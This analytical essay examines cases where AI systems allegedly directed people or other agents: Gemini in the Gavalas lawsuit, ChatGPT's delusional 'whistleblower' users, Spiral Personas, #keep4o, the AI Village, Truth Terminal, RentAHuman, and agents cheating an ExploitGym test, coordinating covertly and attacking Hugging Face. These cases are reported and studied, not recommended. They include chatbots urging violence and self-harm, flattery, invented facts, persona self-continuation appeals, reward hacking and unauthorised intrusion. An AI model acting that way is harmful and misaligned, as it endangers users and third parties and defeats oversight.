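Google said in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, but that AI models "are not perfect". It also said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The transcripts partly support this. Jargon found several reminders that Gemini was a language model engaged in role play, some attempts to end the conversation, and a couple of referrals to help in the final exchange. Google did not deny in the statement that Gemini had sent Gavalas to the airport.

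### Who did the work

If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas and the chatbot divided most of the six tasks of an operational layer between the two of them.

| Task | Who did it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Gavalas | Taking the messages as real instructions from his wife |
| Planning | Gemini, allegedly | A truck to intercept, a mannequin to fetch, an address and a door code |
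| Supply | Gavalas | Knives, transport and time |
| Assignment | Nobody | There was only one person to send |
| Concealment | Gemini, allegedly | Telling him to leave no records or witnesses |
| Enforcement | Gemini, allegedly | Affection, and warnings that federal agents were watching him |

Gemini also gave Gavalas a reason to act. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that, according to the complaint, Gemini convinced him that he "had been chosen to lead a war" to free it from digital captivity. It also named enemies, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A chatbot cannot drive to Miami or carry a knife, so Gavalas had to find the nerve to go and do everything physical himself.

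He could ask the persona for instructions at any hour, so he did not need a lieutenant to relay them. Almost no one at Rajneeshpuram had such direct access to their leader. But he could not discuss the instructions with anyone else who had received them, because Xia appeared only in his own conversation with Gemini.

Because Gavalas had no accomplices, there was also nobody in a position to object to the mission at the airport, whereas some of Sheela's followers had objected to killing Charles Turner. Gavalas had once mentioned to his father, Joel, that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real, which Joel found odd but not alarming. Gemini's messages later suggested that Gavalas could not trust his father, and according to the complaint, Gemini called Joel a "foreign intelligence asset". These messages discouraged Gavalas from talking to the person most likely to tell him that the mission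 made no sense.

A lone actor is also hard to stop in advance. In all four human groups, people eventually talked or outsiders noticed something. Before Gavalas died, Google was probably the only other party with a record of his plans. According to AI Law Wiki, the complaint alleges that his account set off 38 "sensitive query" flags for self-harm and violence and that nobody intervened. If so, Google's software detected a problem, but an employee may not have read the messages. This allegation and Google's point about the hotline could both be true, because a referral reaches only the user, who in this case believed that federal agents were after him.

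### Why there was no truck

A language model writes text that plausibly follows from the text before it. The address of a storage facility is public, so it may be in a model's training data or the model may be able to look it up. The contents of a particular truck and the code to a particular door are private, so a model can only invent them unless somebody supplies them. Gemini could therefore give Gavalas a real address and a false code in the same confident tone.

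This mixture may have been more persuasive than pure invention. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Jargon that the real addresses added to Gavalas's belief, and that "if there was no building there" he might have realised it was a fantasy. Edelson has an interest in making this argument, but it is reasonable. Gavalas could check the address by driving to it, and when he found the building, he had some reason to trust the rest. IBTimes UK reports that, among other changes, the family wants the court to make Google block invented stories tied to real locations and targets.

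Sheela's circle could send people to look for Turner's house and correct a mistake before anyone acted on it. Gavalas was the Gemini persona's only source of information about the outside world, including the facility. If he had stayed at home and claimed to have gone there, its next reply would probably have been much the same.

Gavalas kept believing after the missions failed. A charismatic leader who fails repeatedly can lose his followers, but a story about a secret war makes a failed mission easy to explain. The broken code became a sign that enemies had found out. Money 105.5's *Lawsuit* reports that, according to the complaint, Gemini响 claimed after the truck failed to appear that it had proof Gavalas was under federal investigation, and sent him back to the airport to retrieve his captive AI wife.

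After the missions failed, Gemini's messages presented the user's death as the only way for the two of them to be together, and set a time for it. He repeatedly said that he was afraid and that he worried about what his death would do to his family. The missions had required a truck and a code that did not exist, but the last request did not depend on anything Gemini had made up, so a missing object could not prevent him from carrying it out.

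The complaint also claims that the only thing that prevented an attack at the airport "was that no truck appeared". This is partly speculation, because Gavalas might have lost his nerve. Treating the missing truck as luck is also a little misleading, since the robot was almost certainly invented and the mission could never have worked as described. But an armed man who expected enemies could still have hurt a driver or a guard. A user may also pick a real target, as Jaswant Singh Chail did in 2021 when he took a crossbow to Windsor Castle after telling a Replika companion that he meant to kill the Queen.

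### Users sent to warn the authorities

Chatbots have also urged users to do things that are legal and need no equipment, such as writing to officials. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, had spent about 300 hours over three weeks that May talking to OpenAI's ChatGPT. A question about pi grew into a supposed new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT, which he called Lawrence, told him that the mathematics could break the encryption protecting global payments and communications, and that he should warn people.

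Brooks did so, writing to computer security specialists and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Almost nobody answered, though one mathematician at an American federal agency asked for proof. ChatGPT told him the silence showed how serious the discovery was, and suggested that a security agency was probably watching him.

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He finally described the discovery to Gemini, which replied that the chance of its being true was close to zero. Gemini is also the product that allegedly drew Gavalas into a delusion. It was probably no better than ChatGPT at judging such claims, but it had not spent three weeks building the story with Brooks, so nothing earlier in the conversation pushed it to agree.

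Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had a similar experience, which Hill had reported two months earlier. He asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a computer simulation, and it encouraged him to believe that he was trapped in one. When he accused it of lying, it replied that it had lied and had done the same to twelve other people, and it gave him a plan for exposing it to OpenAI and the press. There is no reason to think these people existed. Torres contacted Hill, among others, and by then journalists at her newspaper had received quite a few messages from users whom ChatGPT had told to blow the whistle. He also wrote to OpenAI's customer support and got no reply.

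Neither man persuaded officials or experts to act on the supposed discovery, although Torres got a journalist to investigate the chatbot. In both cases the chatbot provided a cause and a list of people to approach, much as Gemini allegedly provided Gavalas with a target. But an expert who receives a letter is outside the conversation and can ask for evidence. According to his family, Gavalas's missions were secret, so no outsider asked him for any.

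### Was it a plan or a story?

Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesperson called Gavalas's conversations part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. That description fits how language models work. If a user talks to a chatbot as a conscious being held captive, then a captor, a rescue attempt and a setback are all plausible next developments. Each reply only has to follow from the conversation so far, so the model could produce this story without planning it in advance or wanting a robot body.

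The false door code supports this reading, since a real attempt to get the mannequin would need a code that opened the door and a thriller would not. "Mission" and "plan" may therefore be the wrong words for Gemini's part, even if they describe what Gavalas believed he was carrying out.

But role-play normally requires both sides to know they are playing, and Gavalas apparently did not. He had quit his job and, by his own account, had taken knives to a real address. A friend who had been playing along would have stopped then. A chatbot lacks a friend's judgment, so its maker has to build in a way for it to stop, and the family's strongest complaint is that Google did not do this well enough.

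The lawyers go further and claim that Google designed Gemini to "never break character" (Fortune, 2026). That seems inconsistent with the transcripts, in which Gemini broke character several times. It would be fairer to say that the story resumed after each break.

The full logs would help settle how far each side was responsible. They should show who first mentioned the robot, the airport and the weapons, and who restarted the story after each reminder that Gemini was only a language model. If Gavalas asked for Xia back, he was helping to keep the fiction going, though he may have been too ill to see it as fiction. If Gemini resumed the role of Xia in reply to an ordinary message, Google's defence is much weaker. The logs may also show whether Gavalas ever asked if the missions were real, and what Gemini replied.

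In May 2026, Google filed a motion to dismiss the case before trial. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) gives the filing date as May 13, while Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) gives it as May 15. Google argues that the family's claims about Gemini's design are really about the words it produced. It says that such claims have consistently failed under product liability law, which courts developed for physical goods, and that allowing them would raise difficult questions about free speech.

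In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not persuaded by a related argument, that the Constitution protects chatbots' output as speech. Google and Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, made this argument after Megan Garcia sued them. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway replied that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" count as speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She let the case go ahead, but this was an early ruling, and the court in California does not have to follow it.

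The motion to dismiss is the latest known step in the Gavalas case, and the judge may have ruled on it since. If Google wins, the public may never see most of the 2,000 pages.

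## Users who spread AI personas and campaigned to keep GPT-4o

Unlike Jonathan Gavalas, some chatbot users found others who shared their beliefs. In 2025, people posted on Reddit on behalf of personas they believed had awakened inside ChatGPT. Thousands of accounts on X also protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model that apparently produced most of those personas.

### Spiral Personas

Adele Lopez (2025) began the research for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. She went through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and concluded that psychosis was the exception. More often, she found users promoting what she called "Spiral Personas", AI personas that wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awakening.

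She found almost no examples from before January 2025 and only a few until the start of April, when the number jumped. She suspects an update on 27 March, because the update many people blamed, which made GPT-4o flatter its users, came in late April, after the jump. She arranged a typical case by month, partly to make the story easier to follow, and noted that the order and timing varied a good deal.

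| Month in 2025 | Stage | What the user typically did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Awakening | Reported that an entity had emerged in ChatGPT, sometimes after pasting in a prompt found online |
| May | Pair, or "dyad" | Introduced the persona on Reddit with a manifesto in its name, then posted about little else |
| June | Project | Took on work for the persona |
| July | Peak | Posted text that came almost entirely from the chatbot, often in exchanges with other people's personas |
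| August | Decline | Returned to earlier interests, or mourned GPT-4o |

The June projects come closest to what lieutenants do. They took several forms, and one user often combined them.

- Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to evoke a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the right sort of character.
- They saved "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restart it later, on another company's model if necessary. Experienced users wrote guides for people without technical skills.
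- They founded forums, chat servers and websites, often after moderators elsewhere had removed their posts. There they shared seeds and promoted "Spiralism", a loose quasi-religious doctrine.
- They published long manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to end up in the text on which companies train future models.
- They argued for AI rights, with fairly consistent demands. This was the work Lopez was most comfortable with, because it was mostly open and honest.

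In one case, two chatbots began exchanging messages in base64, an encoding most people cannot read without a computer. Their users kept copying the messages back and forth, presumably without knowing what they said. Lopez decoded the messages and found commitments to non-violence, among other things. The users were in much the same position as the driver at Rajneeshpuram who took Ava Avalos to restaurants without knowing she was poisoning food.

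According to Lopez, the persona usually started the project, and most of the users had not been the sort of people who write manifestos. If so, the chatbots planned the projects and their users carried them out. But she worked mainly from public posts and found only a few transcripts. A post shows the result of a conversation, but not who first suggested the project. A user who had always wanted to found a movement could have asked ChatGPT to help.

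She also chose her cases by hand, and has no figure for how many people met such a persona and lost interest, or pasted in a seed and saw no effect. She lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but these are impressions because she had no comparison group. Her evidence on what users did is much better, since anyone could read the forums and copy the seeds.

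Many users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which Lopez takes as a sign that the same themes arose independently. But most of these users were talking to the same model, and some had pasted in the same prompts, so one would expect similar text whether or not the model had any aims.

### Altruists or hosts

The commenter nostalgebraist objected that the essay examined the personas' writing closely but said little about what the users believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble, and that posting strange text will help it, has an ordinary reason to post. The commenter called this "misguided altruism" and doubted that parasitism was a good comparison. Describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches would leave out that Christians believe it.

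Lopez agreed that most of these users took Spiralism at least somewhat seriously and acted largely out of altruism and curiosity. She thought they were also motivated by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had "seeded and reinforced". She classified the AI personas as parasitic regardless of whether users consented. She wrote that a fungus controlling an ant's behaviour would still be a parasite even if the ant felt happy and wanted to share the feeling.

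The ant comparison makes a fair point about harm, but it doesn't explain why people did the work. Unlike ants, people could read a manifesto and find it unconvincing, and many readers on ordinary forums complained about the posts or removed them. The objection also fits the human groups better, since followers such as Avalos acted on their beliefs. Another commenter asked how Lopez knew that the personas had planted the self-importance and not just encouraged what was already there. There are too few transcripts to tell which happened.

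### The text pattern and the persona

A few months later, Raymond Douglas took the biological comparison further in *Persona Parasitology*. A parasite has to reproduce, and he argues that what reproduces here is a pattern of text that passes between people and models, rather than the persona, which he calls a symptom of the pattern. The pattern is rather like a virus, which cannot move or act by itself.

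A persona can therefore be kind, and even sincerely want to live peacefully with humans, while the pattern that produced it spreads aggressively and harms people. Users who judge a persona by how it treats them would learn little about this risk.

Douglas borrows his predictions from a trade-off in biology. A parasite gains by taking more from its host, but loses if the host dies before passing it on. The balance depends on how the parasite spreads.

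| Route | What the user has to do | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Keep coming back for months | Low |
| Posting on forums | Function long enough to post, and seem well enough to persuade | Higher |
| Seeding the training data of future models | Upload the text once | Potentially highest |
| Exchanges between AI systems | Nothing, once the systems can communicate directly | Unclear, since nothing favours sparing the user |

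He expected different strains to develop within about a year, each suited to one route. He thought features that help a pattern spread, such as pleas for continuity and for AI rights, would persist, while decorative ones such as spirals would change. If companies tried to suppress the personas, he expected subtler versions to appear within months. His least confident prediction was that harm would become either very mild or severe, with fewer cases in between.

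To his credit, Douglas says what would count against his comparison with parasites. It would be of little use if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if the same personas used several routes at once. The users in the 2025 essay already mixed routes, so the strains would have had to separate since then for the comparison to be useful.

The test has become hard to interpret, however. Lopez thought that GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced Spiral Personas without prompting, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. If new cases stopped appearing after that, the model's removal would explain the change without any theory of selection. Douglas also said that strains might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed rare, which makes the prediction harder to disprove.

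His argument raises a problem for calling these users lieutenants. Sheela's followers could be right or wrong about what Rajneesh wanted. But if a pattern of text spreads only because people keep copying it, there may be no wish behind it, and a user who posts a seed is more like someone passing on a chain letter. Users still choose what to post, though, so nostalgebraist's question about what they believed remains.

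### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users filled a Reddit question session with complaints to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), he gave in within five days and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

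Late that September, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered emotional messages with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this, and OpenAI kept the practice as a safety measure. One petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, asked OpenAI to stop and drew about 500 signatures.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the company said only 0.1 percent of daily users still chose the model. A petition started in April 2025, before the first removal, passed 20,000 signatures. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) described the protesters as a "global coalition of AI users and developers". Users in China, who use software to get around a government block on ChatGPT, wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according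 to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. OpenAI removed the model on the scheduled date.

The campaign continued with smaller demands. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, an October 2026 history of the campaign, describes a vigil on 28 February at which about thirty people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. If OpenAI was not ready to decide, the coalition wanted it to promise not to delete them. A supporter called BlueBeba published another proposal for releasing the weights on 7 October. According to ITHome, OpenAI had not responded to any of this.

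### What the posts show about motives

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. Two people read every post. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent said the writer relied on it for work or other practical help; some did both. Most posts fit none of the study's categories for either motive.

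Lai also asked what turned private grief into a public demand. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent also mentioned users' rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. About half of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", included claims about rights. That sample is too small to show a threshold, but the results suggest that many people were objecting to how OpenAI had treated them as customers.

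Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 29 percent mentioned users' rights. Among posts with a specific demand, calls for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility were slightly more common than calls for access to the model. Only about 2 percent of interpretable posts were mainly about switching to something else.

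These percentages are provisional. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort the posts. Checks against other models and a human reader so far cover only the stated reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. Neither study covers the many users who never posted. But their findings are broadly similar, with affection and a sense of unfair treatment both common, even though the studies covered different periods and sorted posts differently.

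The users who spread personas and those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o also seem to have had different ideas of what they were trying to save. Someone who saves a spore assumes that a persona can move to another model. Lai quotes a supporter of #keep4o who said of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Saving a file doesn't help people who think this way, so they have to persuade the company that runs the model to keep it available.

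Much of the pressure fell on Altman, whose account received 231 of the 598 replies in Lai's collection. Neither Lai nor Wu sorted posts by whether they threatened anyone, so their figures cannot show whether OpenAI's staff received threats. Wu does record hostility from within OpenAI. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon." The post later disappeared.

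### Did GPT-4o direct the campaign?

Lopez wrote that GPT-4o "inspired" the August 2025 campaign. She first thought the model had stumbled on a successful tactic, but a few weeks later she was no longer sure it was luck.

The timing makes it unlikely that GPT-4o directly ordered the campaign. Most ChatGPT users could not talk to it between 7 August and its return, so it could hardly have instructed them in the days when the campaign succeeded. Earlier conversations might have prepared them, but OpenAI had given no warning, so hundreds of separate instances would have had to encourage protest with no information about what would prompt it.

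OpenAI's decisions explain the timing much better. In Wu's data, posting surged when the company first removed the model, and again in early 2026 around the announcement of its retirement and the retirement itself. Users all lost the same model at once, and a hashtag was enough to bring them together. Some had already met on forums such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people discuss romantic relationships with chatbots. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of that forum, classified about 12 percent of its discussions as community support, a category that included advocacy.

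In early 2026 users had two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's removal, during which they could still talk to it. Some probably asked it to draft slogans and letters, since drafting text is a normal use of ChatGPT. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition to release the model's weights, is signed by "Users, developers, researchers, and companions", and some of those companions may be chatbots. Helping a user with a letter she has already decided to write is still very different from directing her.

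GPT-4o could have influenced the campaign without suggesting anything. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of safety across several GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. That seems right, and it doesn't require the model to have a plan or wish. OpenAI trained a model that many people found warm, and some of them defended it when the company withdrew it. This falls below a hint on the scale of authorisation, because users didn't have to guess at GPT-4o's wishes before wanting it back.

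Chat logs from before 7 August could change this assessment if they showed GPT-4o repeatedly urging users, without being asked, to resist its removal. Lopez also worried that future models will learn from the public record that such campaigns work, though they will also learn from it that the next campaign failed.

### Why the campaign won only once

The August campaign almost certainly caused the reversal. OpenAI later said it had brought GPT-4o back after hearing from some paying subscribers, who wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred the model's conversational style. The concession was also fairly easy to make, because OpenAI had removed the model only days before and could restore it as an option for people who were already paying.

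The second campaign failed even though it was larger. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026. By then, the protesters' best argument had weakened. In August users could say that they had been given no time to prepare, but by February they had had six months, along with about two weeks' formal notice. OpenAI had also added settings to its newer models that let users choose a friendlier or warmer style.

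The figure of 0.1 percent also hurt the campaigners' case, although it understates how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o. One petition pointed out that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. Even so, Clubic calculated that 0.1 percent of 800 million users would be 800,000 people, far more than ever signed a petition.

Lawsuits probably also influenced OpenAI's decision to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In August 2025, families began suing the company over deaths, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. After that, keeping the model in ChatGPT longer risked adding to OpenAI's legal trouble. The company gave low usage as its reason for removing the model, and no public document shows how much the lawsuits influenced the decision.

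### Organisers without authority

Users in both groups did most of the work that lieutenants do, though the chatbots may have done much of the planning for the Spiral projects.

| Task | Spiral Personas | The #keep4o campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Little needed, since users mostly posted the persona's own text | Users mostly stated their own wishes, and a minority spoke of the rights of AI |
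| Planning | Usually the persona, according to Lopez; possibly the user | Users, who drafted petitions, a press release and proposals |
| Supply | Accounts, time, websites and saved files | Time, signatures and materials for the vigil |
| Assignment | Each user took on work for his or her own persona | Volunteers chose what to do |
| Concealment | Some coded messages and symbols | Little use for it, since the campaign needed publicity |
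| Enforcement | No known penalty for stopping | No known penalty for stopping |

Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts that Lai studied, and more than half of the 381 accounts posted only once. But heavy posting does not give anyone a lieutenant's authority, and there is no evidence that the busiest supporters told others what to do or that others felt bound to obey them.

The petitions suggest the same thing. The main one had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. Supporters also started the one against switching models, one for releasing the weights, which got 472 signatures, and *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, which got about 1,200. These petitions had different demands and competed for the same signatures. Anyone who disliked the existing petition could write another, and no one was in a position to stop them. A lieutenant in charge of the campaign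 would probably have settled on one demand.

Some of the Spiral users were better placed to gain authority. A person who founds a forum can usually delete posts and ban members, and so control which seeds others see. Lopez doesn't describe anyone using that power to command others, though public posts might not reveal it. She reports that personas often gave their users the title "Flamebearer", a small version of Weber's social honour. Unlike the ranks that Asahara awarded, the title came from each user's own chatbot, so it gave the holder no standing over other users.

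It would also have been hard for anyone to become the sole channel to GPT-4o, because other users could ask it themselves. Asking it became harder after February 2026, because people then needed the API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. BlueBeba was still using the API to hold live video conversations with GPT-4o in October. OpenAI is due to remove the model from the API too on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If it does so without releasing the weights, supporters will have only old logs and saved personas to consult, and the people who hold them will be harder to contradict.

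## AI systems that used volunteers, paid workers and other AI agents

Many of the users who spread Spiral Personas or campaigned for GPT-4o were attached to a chatbot. Other people have worked for AI systems without any obvious affection for them, and AI agents have worked for one another. Most accounts of these cases come from the people who ran the projects. The main exception is an outside investigation of OpenAI's agents.

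### A volunteer for the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several language models work together as agents. In 2025 their task was to organise an event where people could take part in *Resonance*, an interactive story the agents had written.

OpenAI's o3 was responsible for finding a venue. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, written by the people who run the project, describes how o3 invented a budget, a phone and a contact list. The other agents tended to believe what they read and saved these inventions to their own memories as facts. After weeks without a venue, a staff member called Adam told the agents to stop looking, pick a public park without a permit, and focus on getting people to come. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

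According to AI Digest, the agents then made several sign-up forms for the event that the public could not open, and o3 kept sharing broken links because it typed them from memory. Users eventually taught the agents to paste links instead. Two days before the event, the agents had no human facilitator and thought nobody was coming. Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, then opened the actual form and found eight sign-ups.

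Larissa Schiavo volunteered to run the event. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, she recalls writing to the agents the day before to remind them she was still waiting for their guide. They never confirmed the arrangements, but she went anyway. She chose a flat area near the park's toilets, and brought a laptop and a satellite internet kit because phone reception there was poor. The agents came online at 6 p.m., half an hour before she was due to arrive, and at 6:08 they sent her some slides, two posters and a QR code that did not work.

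The agents had written the story and publicised the event, but people made the decisions that allowed it to happen. Adam chose the type of venue, and Schiavo decided to go ahead, where to stand and what equipment she would need. She acted without hearing from the agents, as a lieutenant sometimes does without hearing from a leader, though she risked only a wasted evening. The messages she quotes sound like someone dealing with a disorganised client and show no attachment to the agents. AI Digest was describing its own project, but its account is unflattering, and Schiavo's account supports its description of how late everything was.

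### Truth Terminal and its keeper

Schiavo helped for an evening, but Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, has looked after Truth Terminal since he created it in 2024. The AI system posts jokes and manifestos on X. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey built it by further training an open-source language model on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. In October 2024 its posts inspired a cryptocurrency token, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), and some people began calling the bot the first AI millionaire.

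Ayrey asks Truth Terminal what it wants and then works to carry out its wishes, according to the BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). In a statement relayed by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said that he managed the bot's cryptocurrency wallet, would transfer it to a legal entity, and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. He later announced a foundation to hold the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that this was a short-term solution and that the eventual aim was to make the bot autonomous.

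Ayrey has much more power over Truth Terminal than Sheela had over Rajneesh, although he looks like a very loyal lieutenant. Sheela could control who spoke to Rajneesh and misreport what he wanted, but Ayrey built the bot, words the questions about its desires, and decides which answers to act on. A language model will usually name something when asked what it wants, whether or not it wants anything, and its answer depends partly on how the question is worded. The direction therefore comes mostly from Ayrey, though he may sincerely feel bound by the answers.

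Ayrey has said that Truth Terminal wrote all its own posts. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the bot's freedom to post as limited. Both can be true, because the person who runs an account can leave the writing to a bot and still decide what to publish. A full record of Ayrey's questions, the bot's answers and the requests he turned down would show how far he was following the bot. The foundation might also reduce his control, but only if he does not choose who runs it.

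Of the people in these cases, Ayrey comes closest to a devoted user. He told the BBC that the foundation should safeguard the bot's autonomy until governments give AIs legal rights. But he also had a financial interest, since people had given him 1.25 million GOAT. He said he stopped trading once the hype began because he knew too much about how the bot worked for his trading to be fair. Most of this account comes from Ayrey himself. The people who created and traded the token needed no instructions from him or the bot, and the obvious motive for most of them was money.

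### People for hire

RentAHuman, a website founded by Alexander Liteplo, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. An agent or a person posts a request with a budget, people apply, and the worker sends proof that the task is done, such as a photograph. *Rent a human*, from heise online, reports that, according to the platform, workers are paid only when the agent is fully satisfied.

There seems to be no public count of completed tasks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) gives the platform's figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups, but people can sign up out of curiosity, as the commentary's author did. In Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, so this doesn't measure completed tasks either.

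The few details about actual jobs suggest there was little work early on. *Rent-a-Human*, by Landes, describes a $40 request to collect a parcel from a post office, which drew thirty applicants but was never completed at the time of writing. The site then claimed more than 70,000 registered workers for about 70 AI agents, though researchers could see only 83 worker profiles. *RentAHuman Platform Review*, by speckx, summarises the experience of someone who looked for work there and was mostly offered the chance to promote AI start-ups. These two cases are thin evidence, and business may have improved since.

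The worker does the job for money, not out of attachment, and may not know whether an AI is involved, since people also write requests on the site. JURIST notes that the AI agents usually work for a company or developer. In such cases the AI is closer to a lieutenant than a leader, because it passes on the wishes of somebody the worker never meets.

Requiring proof also gives an agent some evidence that a task was done, which Gemini lacked when Jonathan Gavalas reported from the airport. A picture of a parcel, for example, suggests that a worker went to the post office, though a dishonest worker could fake the photograph. But hired workers have little reason to keep going after something goes wrong, or to keep an employer's secret. They would be most useful for a covert operation if they did not know they were part of one, like the driver who took Avalos to the restaurants in The Dalles.

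### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some of those with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another. A few days later, many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

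Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

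The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators when making some judgment calls. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

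The agent that founded the main message board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later a second agent, PHASEONE[big], arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] began dividing up the work. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and those that accepted often passed parts on to others.

| Agent | Part in the work |
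|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | Started the board, asked whether anyone had access to Hugging Face, and handed its notes to a successor |
| PHASEONE[big] | Assigned work on cheating the test, and later some tasks in the attack |
| 38148c | Found login details for Hugging Face and shared them on the board |
| JAN183411 | Made the breakthrough that took the agents deeper into the company's systems, then coordinated others |
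| LILY | Also coordinated the attack, assigning agents to particular parts of it |
| ARVO36861B | Pressed another agent to sacrifice its own run |

PHASEONE[big] had less control than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests when it describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy" and PHASEONE[big] as its "new boss". Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10 percent of the board's assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. It led much of the effort to cheat the test, but it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

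Most agents also seem to have joined the attack without being told to. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. It classified 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored, and only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but the labels fit the timing, because hundreds of agents switched to the attack after reading on the board about a breakthrough. Every agent could read the same messages, so in this respect the board worked more like Synanon's internal broadcasts than like Sheela's private meetings.

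The attack lost momentum on 12 July, after JAN183411 and other coordinators stopped running. A large share of all the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs, so the decline doesn't show how much the other agents depended on the coordinators.

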